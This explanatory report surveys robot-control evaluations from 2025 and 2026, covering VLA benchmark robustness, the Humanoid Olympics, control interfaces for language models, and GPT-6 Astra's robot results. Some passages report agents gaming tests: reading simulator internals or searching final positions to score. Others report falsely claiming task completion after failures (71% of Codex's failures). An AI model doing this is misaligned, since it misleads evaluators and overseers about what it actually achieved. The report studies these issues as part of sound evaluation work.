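| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 |

π0-FAST ranks last of these four on the original benchmark but handles a moved camera best. The policies score relatively well with reworded instructions. To test whether this was because they understand language, the researchers deleted the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the policies usually still went for the soup, and their success rate fell almost to zero.

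When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, success fell to nearly zero, so these policies depend on what the cameras see and do not simply replay recorded movements. Several also coped quite well with extra objects on the table. They seem to have learned to respond to a familiar-looking scene by moving to a certain place, when they should have learned to move to a certain object. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, a policy can ignore the instruction and still do the right task. Toyota guarded against this by designing some simulated scenes that look the same at the start of several different tasks.

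By Harding and Sharadin's test, a policy that is "trying" to pick up the salad dressing should change its movement when the bottle moves. A policy that still reaches for the bottle's old position is like the model told to answer 57 to every question. If it scores 95% on LIBERO, that is good evidence that it can repeat a movement in a familiar scene, but not that it can pick up whatever someone names.

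Failing when the camera moves is less damning, because a factory can bolt its camera in place and some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus are large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance. Part of the weakness also came from the training data. After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, one version of OpenVLA-OFT raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

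Newer policies cope better with the variations in LIBERO-Plus. In *E0.5* (2026), a policy trained only on the original LIBERO tasks succeeded in 8,905 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, or about 89%. Another policy, in *RoboSeed* (2026), fell from 96.8% on LIBERO to 80.0% on the variants. *Flex-π* (2026) found that the published LIBERO-Plus software had mistakenly added camera and starting-position labels to instructions that should have stayed the same. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from this error, although it would have had little effect on a policy that ignores its instructions.

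A high average can also hide complete failures. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on one group of tasks with 22 kinds of change to the scene. The model scored above 80% with eleven of the changes and 0% with seven. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), further training of a planner that directs a robot policy raised the total number of successes on LIBERO-Plus by fixing 1,547 cases, but it also broke 999 that had previously worked.

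### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, disappointed by a competition in which humanoids boxed, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household tasks that he filmed himself doing. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing one of the tasks autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

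| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
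| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: Physical Intelligence, but with a forbidden tool |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the robot's hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

The table shows the results as of when Holson announced a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Robots had completed nearly all the tasks within three months, over a year sooner than Holson expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15, apparently including the orange, though the company doesn't count it. Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up from a table, while Holson's rules called for dropping the keys into the robot's hand. For some tasks it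 used a robot that couldn't move around, which probably made little difference.

In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era reportedly peeled an orange without tools. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), it also used a key 25% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had and turned a sock inside out 30% faster. Speed was the natural thing to report because Holson had invited challengers to beat the winning times by at least 25%, but a robot that usually fails can still have a fast best run.

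One filmed success can earn a medal in the contest, however many attempts it took, so a medal is weak evidence of how often a robot will succeed. Physical Intelligence partly addresses this by reporting an average success rate of 52%. It also reports average progress of 72%, so if each success counts as 100%, the failed attempts got about 40% of the way through on average. A comparison model without the company's earlier robot training succeeded at none of the tasks.

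Commenters complained that robots had waved sponges around without cleaning much, so Holson tightened one definition of success for the second round: a robot that wipes up ketchup must leave no residue. Holson also dropped the rule against sped-up videos, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to follow it.

### Results from paid work

Some robots now do similar tasks for customers. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot using Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model ran autonomously 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence quoted one of its partners as saying that newer models had reduced fatigue among the partner's remote intervention team, so people were still stepping in.

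The laundry robot's 92% can't be compared directly with the 56% that Figure's robot achieved in unfamiliar homes in September 2026, because the 92% is a share of time and the 56% is a share of whole attempts. If a robot took two minutes to fold each shirt and a person took over for ten seconds of that, the robot would be autonomous about 92% of the time without folding any shirt entirely by itself. That may still suit a laundry business, since one person could look after several robots, but the success rate per attempt is more useful to someone who wants to leave the robot alone at home.

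### What do trials still miss?

Even a careful trial is usually too short to reveal rare failures. A robot that unloads a dishwasher twice a day does so 730 times a year. Fifty successes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, or more than 40 failures a year. To show that the robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, its maker would need about 3,000 successes in a row. At five minutes each, those would take 250 hours, and the maker might have to start again after a major software update.

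These calculations also apply only to conditions like those in the trial. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail on a different table, in different lighting or with a different sock. More attempts with the original sock would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether the robots can handle those changes.

Wear is another problem. Over months of use, rubber fingertips get smooth, joints loosen and someone knocks the camera. Atreya and colleagues thank someone for repairing one of their robot stations during development, and a customer's robot will need repairs too. A short trial on well-maintained hardware can't show how performance changes between repairs.

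Trials also tend to keep people away from the robots. Before RoboArena sent a new policy to its universities, a specially trained evaluator ran it and stood ready to stop it if it became dangerous. This is good practice, but it means the published comparisons leave out policies that failed the check. Humanoids add another danger because, Holson explained, a robot that starts to fall has to throw a leg forward very fast to catch itself. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes officials putting out a fire after a humanoid hit the barrier at the end of a 100-meter final in Beijing. Jonathan Hurst told OPB that true progress will come when humanoids work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories.

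These gaps can all make a robot look better than it is, but trials can also fail to show things it could do. Toyota's large behavior models learned from more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, but the team tested real robots on only eight. RoboArena covers far more tasks because evaluators can ask for anything, but they will mostly ask for things they think a tabletop arm might manage. Physical Intelligence says that before December 2025, no robot had demonstrated the tasks the company attempted from Holson's list. Most of those tasks then needed only a little new training data.

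## How much does the control interface change what a model can do with a robot?

Unlike a vision-language-action model, a general-purpose language model outputs text, so engineers must decide what that text can make a robot do. The model might set the force of every motor, or it might only write "walk forward" to software that handles the walking. The control interface is the level at which a model commands a robot, and changing it can take the same model from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

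In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a broad test of how the control interface changes what a model can do with a robot. Twelve language models from five companies controlled several robot bodies through four kinds of interface. The bodies included a robotic arm, the four-legged Unitree Go2, the Unitree G1 humanoid and simple simulated machines such as a pendulum.

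| Interface | What the language model does | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every small action, such as a motor force or a short movement of the gripper | Carries out the action |
| Code | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into actions | Runs the program many times a second |
| Supervision of a trained policy | Gives the policy instructions, or accepts, edits or replaces its proposed movements | Coordinates the joints |
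| Training a new policy | Designs the network, the training schedule and the reward, a score for good behavior | Trains the policy by trial and error, then runs it |

The ranking of the models also depended on the interface. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good policy for TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that it could not have been in any model's training data. But GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly when it played the game through the other interfaces.

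The researchers combined most of their results into one score on a test suite called Embody. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored highest, at 0.389, and the older Claude Opus 4 scored lowest, at 0.115. Because the score averages over robots and interfaces, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what a model can do with a particular robot.

### Why the researchers paused the simulator

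A legged robot that starts to tip over needs a correction almost at once. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but models that answered without reasoning first managed only 0.2 to 0.4, or one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. At that rate, the robot would fall before the second command arrived. The researchers therefore froze the simulated physics of the legged robots and the simple machines while the model chose its next action.

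The pause makes sense for testing whether a model can work out the right action, because faster computers could later remove the delay. But nobody can pause a real robot halfway through a fall, so the direct-control scores are an upper estimate of what these models could have done with a robot that kept moving. This limit concerns only speed, and better sensors or tools might still have raised the scores.

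Even with the pause, Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced through direct control but could not make it stand up. Writing code worked better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote programs that balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs, though they were far behind at direct control. Programs suit slow models because the model can do its thinking before the robot moves. The humanoid was harder, and no model got it up from a collapsed position.

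### The arm and the cursor

The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm, which stays still while the model thinks. The arm's tasks came from the LIBERO benchmark and included putting a plate on a stove. The model received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the objects' positions. It responded with small movements and rotations of the gripper.

Each model made 200 attempts under direct control, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview did, but finished fewer tasks because it made more mistakes and adjustments.

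The researchers then added a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move it to any point to get the identity and distance of the object there. Across ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 in 50 attempts to 16 in 50 (6% to 32%). Every other model tested with it also improved a lot.

Depth maps and labeled outlines of the objects hardly helped, although they hold the same kind of information. The models therefore probably struggled mainly with reading an exact position from a picture, and much less with deciding where to move once they had it. If so, part of the low score under direct control was due to under-elicitation. Even with the cursor, the best model failed about two times in three.

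A similarly small aid helped with walking. Berman and colleagues set a quadruped eleven tasks, such as finding a marked table, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. The language model set the robot's speed and direction, while a trained gait policy kept it upright and moved its legs. Most commercial quadrupeds have such policies available, and Anthropic has noted that none of the tasks in Project Fetch, its trials with the same type of robot, involved low-level control. Telling the model which way the robot faced, in degrees, improved the overall score of every model and setting tested. A camera view from behind the robot added 10.7 points out of 100 to Mythos Preview's score but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

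Interface aids can also mislead a model. On a physical Go2, Opus 4.6 used a crosshair in the center of the camera image to correct its course down a hallway. On another run, it reasoned that a trash can was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of meters.

The researchers also asked models to walk the real quadruped once around the office corridors, using only vision. Every model failed, even when the researchers changed the software or gave it extra advantages, which makes the result more convincing. Some models walked past the opening to the next corridor, and others wrongly judged that they had turned into it. Still, the test was informal, and a robot with a map might manage the same route.

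### Supervising a trained policy

For supervised control of the arm, Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, which MolmoAct already handled well, every language model did far better than it had under direct control, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's performance than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did, because it overrode good movements more often.

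The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own, so a supervisor that accepted every proposal would always fail. Older Claude models and GPT-5.4 still followed the policy fairly closely. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 sometimes succeeded, and only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Each model had just 36 attempts, so the order of the models that rarely succeeded is uncertain. Mythos Preview's readiness to override the policy may explain both its loss on the familiar tasks and its gain on the new ones.

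### Levels of abstraction in CaP-X

When a model controls a robot through code, its success also depends on the functions it can call. A high-level function might find a named cube and return a good way to grasp it. With only low-level functions, the model has to outline the cube in the image, convert those pixels into positions in space, choose among possible grasps and calculate the joint angles.

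Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, built a suite of 187 simulated tasks to study this, and compared twelve models on seven of them. In the basic test, a model had one chance to write a program, at one of four levels:

- high-level functions, with exact object positions from the simulator
- high-level functions, with positions estimated from camera images
- low-level functions, with examples of how to use them
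- low-level functions, with descriptions but no examples

Average success rose with each step up this list. Programs written with low-level functions crashed more often, but that explains only part of the difference. Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs with the same functions, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time, which no model matched in a single try. However, the comparison favored the researchers, who could test and debug their programs and spent two to three weeks on each of the hardest tasks.

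Most models did better when they could revise their programs after seeing the printed output and error messages from each run. They did worse when raw camera images were added to this feedback, but better when a separate vision model added a written description of what had changed in the scene. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with only low-level functions as it did with high-level ones.

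Images may be less of a problem for newer models. Berman and colleagues also tried replacing images with written descriptions. Older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are newer than any Claude model in CaP-X, did slightly worse.

Fu and colleagues also collected functions that the twelve models had written in successful programs and kept nine that seemed useful for many tasks. Their agent, CaP-Agent0, uses these functions and the written feedback, and merges several draft programs into one. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. In a separate test with a wheeled humanoid, it picked up a radio in 56% of 25 attempts, compared with 24% for programs written in one go with low-level functions and 36% for a human-written program.

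The researchers also ran CaP-Agent0 on the LIBERO-PRO tests that trained policies had failed. When they changed which object the instruction named, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14% to 18% of attempts on each group of tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 1% at most. When they moved the objects instead, CaP-Agent0 did slightly better than π0.5 on one group of tasks and worse on the other two. Its main advantage was that it acted on the instruction, which the trained policies had learned to ignore.

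### The same model with different interfaces

Comparisons are easiest to interpret when only the interface changes. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 interfaces on 30 simulated tasks, with 150 attempts for each, using two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code succeeded in 45.3% of attempts when it could only move the gripper in steps of fixed size, one per reply, and in 80.7% when it could write programs that moved the gripper any distance.

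Codex's results ranged only from 64.0% to 80.7%. Even if all 13 interfaces were equally good, luck alone could put the best roughly 12 points above the worst with 150 attempts each. Luck could therefore explain much of Codex's 17-point gap, but not most of Claude Code's 35-point gap.

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a virtual gripper drawn over the picture of the scene. An agent could move the virtual gripper, look at the result and adjust it as many times as needed before sending the real gripper to the same place. In the comparison condition, agents had the same images and robot controller but no preview. With the preview, Opus 4.8 went from 6.7% to 65% on six simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra had less room to improve and went from 93% to 100%.

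Interfaces matter for trained policies too. *Think Only When Needed* (2026) tested π0.5 on a real arm, with and without extra software that could change the instruction the policy received. The paper reports that successes rose from 79 to 118 out of 150 with the software, although the policy's weights stayed the same.

Models sometimes do better when they control a robot more directly. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and testing, had GPT-6 Astra use a real two-armed robot to put a named object into the right container. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that a control program the model wrote in advance succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, while the model succeeded in 90% when it watched the cameras and steered the arms itself. The program failed on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps, which its code did not cover.

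| Test | Model | Less successful interface | More successful interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Direct control: 6% | Direct control with a cursor: 32% |
| Hu and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Movements without a preview: 7% | Virtual gripper: 65% |
| Bai and colleagues | Opus 5.5 | One fixed step per reply: 45% | Programs of movements: 81% |
| *Think Only When Needed* | π0.5 | Usual instruction: 53% | Instruction that software can change: 79% |
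| Toropov | GPT-6 Astra | Program written in advance: 30% | Steering by camera: 90% |

The tasks differ, so the percentages can only be compared within a row.

### Fewer decisions or more feedback?

An interface with small commands requires a model to make many decisions, and it can get any of them wrong. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes one way to reduce that number, in which the model gives simple commands to move or rotate the gripper, like those in a video game, and other software plans the path and completes the motion. Such commands may also suit a language model because its training data includes similar ones.

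Bai and colleagues used three of their interfaces to separate the effect of making fewer decisions from the effect of feedback. Claude Code succeeded 57.8% of the time when it gave one command per reply, and 65.6% when it could send several commands at once but saw nothing until they had all finished. When it could write programs that checked the scene partway through and responded to what they found, it succeeded 75.6% of the time.

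Programs lost their advantage over single commands on a real robot. On five tasks in simulation, Claude Code's programs succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 66.7% for single commands. On the physical arm, programs succeeded 36% of the time and single commands 42%, roughly a tie. Real grasps slip, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differed by 1.5 centimeters. One program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and then reported success. A model that gives one command at a time has more chances to notice such errors.

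The level of detail in the feedback also matters. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent revised its robot programs after failed runs. In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench but kept missing because an earlier step in the program wrongly estimated the position of the wrench's ring. When the agent was told only how each run had ended, it repeatedly rewrote the final reach, and its programs reached 7% success. When it received a report on each step, such as finding the ring or planning the grasp, its programs reached 90%.

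### Whose ability is it?

Fu and colleagues want researchers to judge general-purpose robot agents mainly with low-level functions, because a well-made high-level function can hide a model's poor spatial reasoning. Berman and colleagues want safety assessments to include trained policies, because a real robot would probably come with them. These positions are compatible. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands geometry should remove the high-level functions, while a company about to connect the model to a robot should test it with everything the robot will have.

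Mythos Preview completed 6% of the tasks without the cursor and 32% with it. The cursor would complete none without a model to use it, so the 32% depends on both. Neither test can divide a score into separate shares for the model and the interface. It is more useful to ask how the score changes when one part is replaced and the others stay the same.

Mythos Preview still chooses where to look and how to move when it has the cursor, so it is fair to say that it can do about a third of these tasks under that condition. The condition matters because a real robot would need a depth sensor and object-recognition software to get the information the cursor provides, and both make mistakes.

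With the trained gait, the robot's ability to walk comes from the gait policy, which coordinates the legs whichever language model is used. But success at finding the marked table depends mostly on the language model, since different models scored differently with the same gait.

On familiar tasks, the credit for the supervised arm's successes belongs to MolmoAct, which did better without supervision. On the new tasks, MolmoAct never succeeded alone, so the credit belongs to MolmoAct and its supervisor together. Harding and Sharadin's view that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model fits this case well, because MolmoAct is itself a trained model that can complete tasks alone, whereas a compass only adds one number to the prompt.

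Google DeepMind's *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing each part of a system in which a language model planned the steps and a vision-language-action model, the policy, carried them out. Replacing the policy made a big difference, while replacing a small planner with a larger one made little difference as long as the planner could reason before answering. A high score from that system would therefore reflect the policy more than the planner's size, though harder planning tasks might change that.

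When a model controls a robot by writing code, evaluators can also check how much of the program came from the model and how much from the skills it was given. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same library of expert-written robot skills and compared every line of the models' first programs with it. Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, and Sonnet 5 both started with a 45% success rate. After two rounds of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and Sonnet 5 reached 46%. About 24% of the lines in Opus 5's first programs were new, compared with 4% to 7% for Sonnet 5 and three other models.

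Counting lines is a crude measure, because reusing a good function is often the right choice and a trivial rewrite can count as new code. The difference between the two models after feedback is better evidence. Both had the same expert skills, so the skills can't explain why only one improved much.

The nine functions in CaP-Agent0's library came from successful programs that twelve models wrote for the same seven tasks Fu and colleagues then used to test the agent. The agent's success on those tasks is therefore partly due to the other models and to the people who organized the collection. The radio task is a fairer test of the library because none of the functions came from attempts at it.

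An interface can also give an agent unintended help. Hu and colleagues at Stanford, who built the virtual gripper, found that agents with general file access might read the simulator's source code to get the exact positions of objects. The researchers blocked that access because an agent might otherwise have earned a high score just by finding the right file.

### Does testing a model alone understate what it can do?

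Berman and colleagues claim that assessing a model by itself will understate its abilities as part of a "robotic stack", meaning the robot's sensors, policies and other software. The results with the cursor, the virtual gripper and the supervised arm support this claim. Judged only by their direct-control scores of 0 to 5.5%, these models would have seemed almost useless with a robotic arm, which would have been wrong for any arm with a suitable policy or pointing tool.

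"Will" is too strong, however. No test completely isolates a model, because every test uses some interface, and that interface can make a task easier than the one on a real robot would. Examples are the paused simulator and the interface in which Bai and colleagues let the agents choose freely among all types of command. Both Claude Code and Codex succeeded in every simulated attempt at the five tasks, but only 44% of the time with the physical arm.

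The gap may also shrink as models improve. A test without the virtual gripper would have badly underestimated Opus 4.8 but been nearly right about GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of model they are testing, so a low score through one interface is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Low scores through several quite different interfaces are stronger evidence, especially if one of those interfaces has worked for other models.

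A model can show an ability in a separate test but fail to use it when controlling a robot. In Bai and colleagues' tests, 71% of Codex's failed attempts ended with a claim that the task was complete. When the researchers later showed the final camera images from these attempts to the same underlying model in a new session and asked it to judge them, it recognized 81% of the failures. An evaluator who tested the model only on photographs would have overestimated how often it notices its own failures when operating a robot.

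## What did robot tests of 2025 and 2026 reveal about general-purpose models?

In August 2025 a leading general-purpose model could not connect to a robot without help. By November 2026 such models led some robot benchmarks. Better interfaces explain part of this change, and newer models explain the rest. If an old model succeeds once someone gives it a better interface, it had a latent capability that could have been found earlier. If only a newer model succeeds with the same interface, the ability probably came with the newer model, though an even better interface might have helped the old one too.

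### Project Fetch

In August 2025 eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the four who could use the company's Claude model completed seven of eight tasks, while the four who had only the internet completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest of several connection methods and eventually needed a hint from the organizers.

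Anthropic had checked beforehand whether the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy report in a follow-up, also titled *Project Fetch* (2026), that it got stuck connecting to the robot. They then gave a newer model, Opus 4.7, three trials without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on to the next task.

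| | Four tasks that both human teams completed | All five timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The follow-up left out some of the original work. Claude skipped the part that used the manufacturer's handheld controller because it can't hold one. The researchers confirmed that the program Claude wrote for steering the robot worked, but they didn't time a person using it to reach the ball. Three trials are too few to show how reliable the model is.

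Opus 4.7 still failed at the task that gave the project its name. It could move the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but it couldn't control where the ball went. Neither human team had managed to program this. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later did, so the robot is capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models very likely could too, with more time and a better scaffold, but this still needs to be tested.

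The solo test understated what Opus 4.1 could do, because the model never got past the first step, connecting to the robot, and every later task required a working connection. Opus 4.1 may have lacked the ability to connect, which Opus 4.7 had, although Ilie and colleagues don't say how hard anyone tried to get Opus 4.1 past that step. But it probably already had the abilities needed for the later tasks, since with people there to help, it wrote most of the program its team used to control the robot.

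### Coding agents that program a robot

A coding agent is a model with a scaffold for writing, running and debugging software. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent software, unmodified, to control simulated robot arms. They call the system FAEA (Frontier Agent as Embodied Agent). The model, Opus 4.5, wrote a program for the arm, ran it, checked the result and revised the program until it worked or further tries seemed pointless. In one task, a bowl kept moving before the gripper could close on it. The agent worked out from the coordinates that the gripper was pushing the bowl, and found that the gripper had to come down from directly above.

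FAEA solved 84.9% of 120 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. It had solved only 70.6% when limited to ten tries per task, so the lower score understated what the same model could do. But the test conditions were generous, since the agent could read every object's exact position from the simulator and a success after several failures counted in full. The agent also sometimes found shortcuts. On another benchmark, Tsui and colleagues rejected two successes, one because the agent had used the simulator's internal data and the other because it had searched through final positions until one worked.

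VIA, the virtual gripper from Stanford, lets a coding agent control a robot arm directly instead of writing a program to do it. In July 2026 Hu and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts (96.7%) on three LIBERO tasks: turning on a stove, opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate. Their fuller results cover six tasks, and these three were among the easier ones. Fable 5 succeeded 85% of the time over all six tasks and 40% of the time on the hardest.

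These percentages are very weak evidence of which model is better. Opus 4.5 got 84.9% when given exact positions and repeated tries. Fable 5 got 96.7% on three tasks, with simulated cameras that measured depth perfectly and up to an hour for each attempt. In *Claude plays robotics*, Mythos Preview got only 5.5% on LIBERO tasks under direct control but outscored Opus 4.5 overall.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

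OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains long tables of benchmark results for computer use, office work, coding, science and cybersecurity, but no results for robot control. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), begins with the seven points OpenAI considers most important, and none concerns robots. OpenAI may have tested robot control without publishing the results.

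The announcement did hint at this ability by showing 3D models that Astra had made, including a car transmission. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, writes that this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder about robots. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy, and posted the results. By the fifth attempt the painting was remarkably good. Simonian showed all five attempts, which is better practice than showing only the last. Painting suits a slow model because the paper stays still however long the model takes.

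Other people soon posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers and driving a car around a parking lot. Within weeks, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had also connected Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid and let it explore a kitchen it had never seen. Astra used the robot's cameras and laser scans to build a 3D copy of the room, which helped it keep track of things out of view. The robot then gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer when somebody asked for it.

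Astra chose among the humanoid's ready-made skills for walking, picking up, placing and opening drawers, but did not work out how to move its joints. Huh and colleagues wanted to know whether a planner this good still needs a vision-language-action model between it and the robot's basic skills. Their films of two tasks show that it can sometimes do without one, but can't establish a success rate or show whether an older model could have directed the same skills. Testing that would require running the older model in Astra's place.

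### Which abilities came with the new model?

VIA provides the best evidence, because Hu and colleagues tested five models both with and without the virtual gripper. Each figure below is the success rate in 60 attempts at six simulated tasks.

| Model | Without the virtual gripper | With the virtual gripper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7% | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 23% | 85% |
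| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25% of the attempts without the virtual gripper and 73% with it. Astra completed 93% without it. Sol could therefore already do much of what seemed new in September, but a test without the virtual gripper didn't show it. Astra's main gain on these tasks was that it hardly needed the virtual gripper.

On the hardest task, Astra showed a different kind of gain over the older models, probably in precision rather than planning. The robot had to build a T from three blocks, with two blocks side by side on top of a third. Every agent worked out that it should turn the bottom block by 45 degrees to support both of the others, but most failed to place the top blocks within the allowed error of about 8 millimeters. With the virtual gripper, Sol succeeded in three of ten attempts and Astra in all ten. Even when Hu and colleagues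 gave Sol written instructions with example positions, it succeeded only four times.

Sol's trouble fitting a square nut onto a peg looks more like under-elicitation. It succeeded in three of ten attempts without written instructions and eight of ten with them. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference. Still, researchers should run experiments like this before crediting a new model with a new ability, giving the old model more help to see whether it catches up.

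On November 25, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a comparison of newer models controlling the same simulated Unitree G1. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the test, AA-Robotics-Sim, which has ten tasks. A model gets five practice runs at each task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms.

| Model | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Full successes in 100 attempts |
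|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The robot and the rules were the same for every model, so the differences in results come mainly from the models, including how well each learned from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with even one piece of laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis says every model lacks the skills for these chores, but it would be safer to say that no model showed them after five practice runs through this interface.

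A new model can also be better with robots because its maker trained it on them. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and that progress up to Opus 4.7 came from general improvement. The company Playground suspects this has changed. Its Robot Intelligence Index combines many benchmarks into one rating, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by ten. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the ratings of 21 language models with their coding scores. The two usually rise together, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher.

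Playground believes that AI companies are now training their models specifically for robot use, though it concedes that public results can't show this. The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits an improvement in a skill that coding tests barely measure, such as judging distances from pictures, which was a main weakness of earlier models. Anyone with access to the training data could quickly settle the question.

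### One model, many scores

Astra's score on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks such as packing boxes and folding clothes, depended heavily on who tested it and how. The robot company Galbot tested Astra on ten of the tasks, with five attempts at each, and reported a 26% success rate when Astra controlled the arms itself (*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 2026). *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.92%, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a joint research team, reports 81.9%.

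The joint team had changed two conditions. It let Astra study the benchmark's training examples beforehand and write itself notes and helper programs, and it allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps probably mattered more on RoboDojo, because success roughly tripled when the team extended only the step limit. The robot could not start over during the extra steps, so it had to notice its own mistakes and recover from them. About three quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the usual limit ended in success.

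The usual limit therefore hid an ability to recover from errors. On physical robots, the joint team could not so easily raise success by allowing more time, because an arm that keeps fumbling with a real glass may break it. Training examples are also harder to get outside a benchmark. They raised Astra's success on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but helped less when the test differed from the examples.

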